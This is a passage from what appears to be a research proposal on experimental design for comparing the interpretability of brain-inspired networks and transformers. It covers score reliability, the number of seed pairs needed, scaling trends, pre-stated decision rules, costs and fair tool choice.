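An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time, and a value near 0 means the differences between features are mostly noise. In tests on sparse autoencoder features from a small language model, drawing new random examples gave an ICC of 0.18 for one common score and about zero for another. The average scores were mostly stable, so the problem would be easy to miss. The study recommends treating values below 0.5 as unreliable. It also recommends that researchers report the text collection, how they chose the examples, how many times they drew them, and which model wrote the descriptions.

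### How many training runs?

Two networks of the same design can differ because of their random starting weights. Testing more neurons from one network cannot show how large these differences are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same point about a study of language models, where 200 test questions are not 200 independent training runs.

Suppose researchers train the designs in pairs, with the same order of training text within each pair, and compare the average scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, they need about:

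Number of pairs = 7.85 · V / Δ²

V is the variance of the difference from pair to pair, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen error rates. The variance has two parts:

V = (spread between training runs)² + 2 · (spread between neurons)² / (neurons per network)

Suppose the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.05, the difference between designs varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and neurons within a network vary with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 100 neurons per network, V is 0.0025 + 0.0008 = 0.0033, and the experiment needs 11 pairs. It would need 33 pairs with 10 neurons per network and 9 pairs with 1,000. Adding more neurons could not reduce this below 8 pairs, because the variation between runs would remain.

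If the spread between runs were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the experiment would need 34 pairs even with 100 neurons per network. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating the spread first, with a pilot of about ten seeds. The formula slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed when samples are small, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) warns that error rates can be wrong when the data do not meet a test's assumptions, so a few extra runs would be sensible.

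The choice of score also affects how many runs the experiment needs. Reveron-Fonseca found that about ten pairs of runs could detect a 10-point difference in success rate, but that a yes/no verdict on whether a network had learned the task would need about a hundred. Random variation in the evaluation accounted for 76% of the variation in that verdict. For the same reason, averaging the neurons' scores would be better than labeling each network "interpretable" or "not interpretable".

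### A ladder of sizes

The experiment should include networks with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. Suppose Dragon Hatchling scores 0.80 at the smallest size and loses 0.08 with each tenfold increase, while the sparse-activity transformer starts at 0.70 and loses 0.03. These numbers are invented, but they show how a large advantage could disappear:

| Parameters | Dragon Hatchling | Sparse-activity transformer | Difference |
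|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 10 million | 0.72 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| 100 million | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 billion, if the trends continue | 0.56 | 0.61 | −0.05 |

The difference starts at 0.10 and shrinks by 0.05 at each step, so the scores are equal after two steps, at 100 million parameters. Someone who tested only the smallest networks would conclude that Dragon Hatchling was much clearer, while someone who tested only billion-parameter networks would conclude the opposite. A small advantage could also grow with scale, as the task requires more features than a conventional network can easily keep apart.

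Two network sizes are too few to estimate the trend reliably from noisy scores. With 14 pairs of runs at each size, 1 million and 10 million parameters, and the spreads assumed above, the 95% interval for the change in the lead per tenfold increase would run from about −0.09 to −0.01. Starting from 0.10, the lead could disappear at about 12 million parameters or persist far beyond the size of any existing network. Adding 14 pairs at 100 million would narrow the interval to about −0.07 to −0.03 and measure the difference at that size directly.

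Even a clear trend may not continue in larger networks. In the SoLU study, the advantage was about the same from 1 to 40 layers and then seemed to drop at 64. Conclusions about networks with billions of parameters should therefore be based on tests of at least a few networks of that size.

### Which results would decide the question?

The researchers should write down what each outcome would mean before they see any scores. In the table, two designs are "equivalent" if the 95% interval for their difference lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. A design "leads" if the interval for its difference from the other lies above zero and the two are not equivalent. Without a rule for equivalence, researchers with too few runs could mistake a failure to find a difference for evidence that there is none. Under the assumptions above, they would need about 14 pairs for an 80% chance of confirming that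 two identical designs are equivalent, compared with 11 to detect a difference of 0.05.

| Result for Dragon Hatchling at matched performance | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Leads all three trained baselines at every size, the lead does not shrink, and interventions agree | The brain-inspired memory makes this design easier to interpret, at least up to 100 million parameters |
| Leads the tuned transformer but is equivalent to the sparse-activity transformer | Sparse activity explains the advantage |
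| Leads both transformers but is equivalent to the version without synaptic memory | Some other part of the design explains the advantage |
| Leads at 1 million parameters but not at 100 million | The advantage is limited to small networks |
| Equivalent to the tuned transformer at every size, with both much clearer when small | Small size explains why small brain-inspired networks look clear |
| Equivalent to or worse than the tuned transformer at every size, with no such trend | The claim is false for this design and task |
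| Intervals too wide for any of these | The experiment needs more runs |

If the neuron scores favour Dragon Hatchling but the interventions or the test for hidden features do not, the result would support only the claim that its neurons are easier to describe. Any conclusion would also apply only to the design and task tested, so a positive result for Dragon Hatchling would not show that the Continuous Thought Machine or a worm-inspired controller is easier to interpret.

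### What would it cost?

Training four designs at three sizes, with 14 runs of each, produces 168 networks. The largest of these use most of the computation, because a network with ten times as many parameters usually trains on about ten times as much text and so needs about 100 times as much computation. Training each design just once at 1 billion parameters would take about seven times as much computation as all 168 smaller networks together. Most academic groups could probably afford the three smaller sizes, and a company could add the 1-billion-parameter networks.

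Scoring 100 neurons in each trained network would require 16,800 descriptions, which AI models can write. Having 30 people judge each neuron once would take about 500,000 responses and cost about $63,000, at the roughly 12 cents per response that Zimmermann and colleagues estimated for image networks. Checking only 500 randomly chosen neurons would cost about $1,900. Both costs could be higher because reading text may take longer than looking at pictures.

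For small controllers, the experiment should take little compute. Reveron-Fonseca completed 188 training runs on a single laptop in about 30 hours, so better-controlled comparisons of worm-inspired networks on the pendulum task should be possible with similar resources.

### Do standard tools favour standard networks?

Designers of brain-inspired networks could object that most interpretability tools were developed for conventional networks. A method that describes neurons one at a time may miss information in Dragon Hatchling's synapses or in the timing of the Continuous Thought Machine's activity. Rodrigues and Kang concluded that recurrent reasoning models need better-suited tools after their probes and sparse autoencoders failed to isolate the features that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model depends on.

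Good evidence supports this concern even for conventional networks. Zimmermann and colleagues noted that researchers had tuned the standard method for generating images that activate a unit mainly on GoogLeNet. To compare nine networks fairly, they adjusted the method's most important settings for each network until the images activated the units to a comparable degree. They could not revisit every choice in the method, and they left out an existing version for vision transformers because one of its steps seemed hard to justify.

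It would be fair to add a second contest in which each design gets its own best tool. One team would try to explain Dragon Hatchling and another the tuned transformer, with the same amount of computing, working hours and space for the final explanation. The Dragon Hatchling team could describe synapses, and the transformer team could use neurons, attention or learned features. The transformer team should not have to use a sparse autoencoder, since Arora and colleagues found ordinary neurons to be just as sparse.

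Each team would develop its method on practice networks, then stop changing it before receiving new networks from separate training runs. Independent judges would use the teams' explanations to predict how these new networks respond to new text and to edited text, such as a passage with one currency replaced by another. The judges would answer the same questions about both kinds of network, so the explanations could be compared even though they use different units. The judges would also make predictions without the explanations, since they could answer many questions just by knowing how language works.

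The two contests could have different winners. If Dragon Hatchling lost when both teams used the common tool but won when each team chose its own tool, that would be evidence that it is easier to interpret with the right method. Researchers would then need to repeat the contest with different teams, because the winning explanation might be due more to its writers' skill than to the network.
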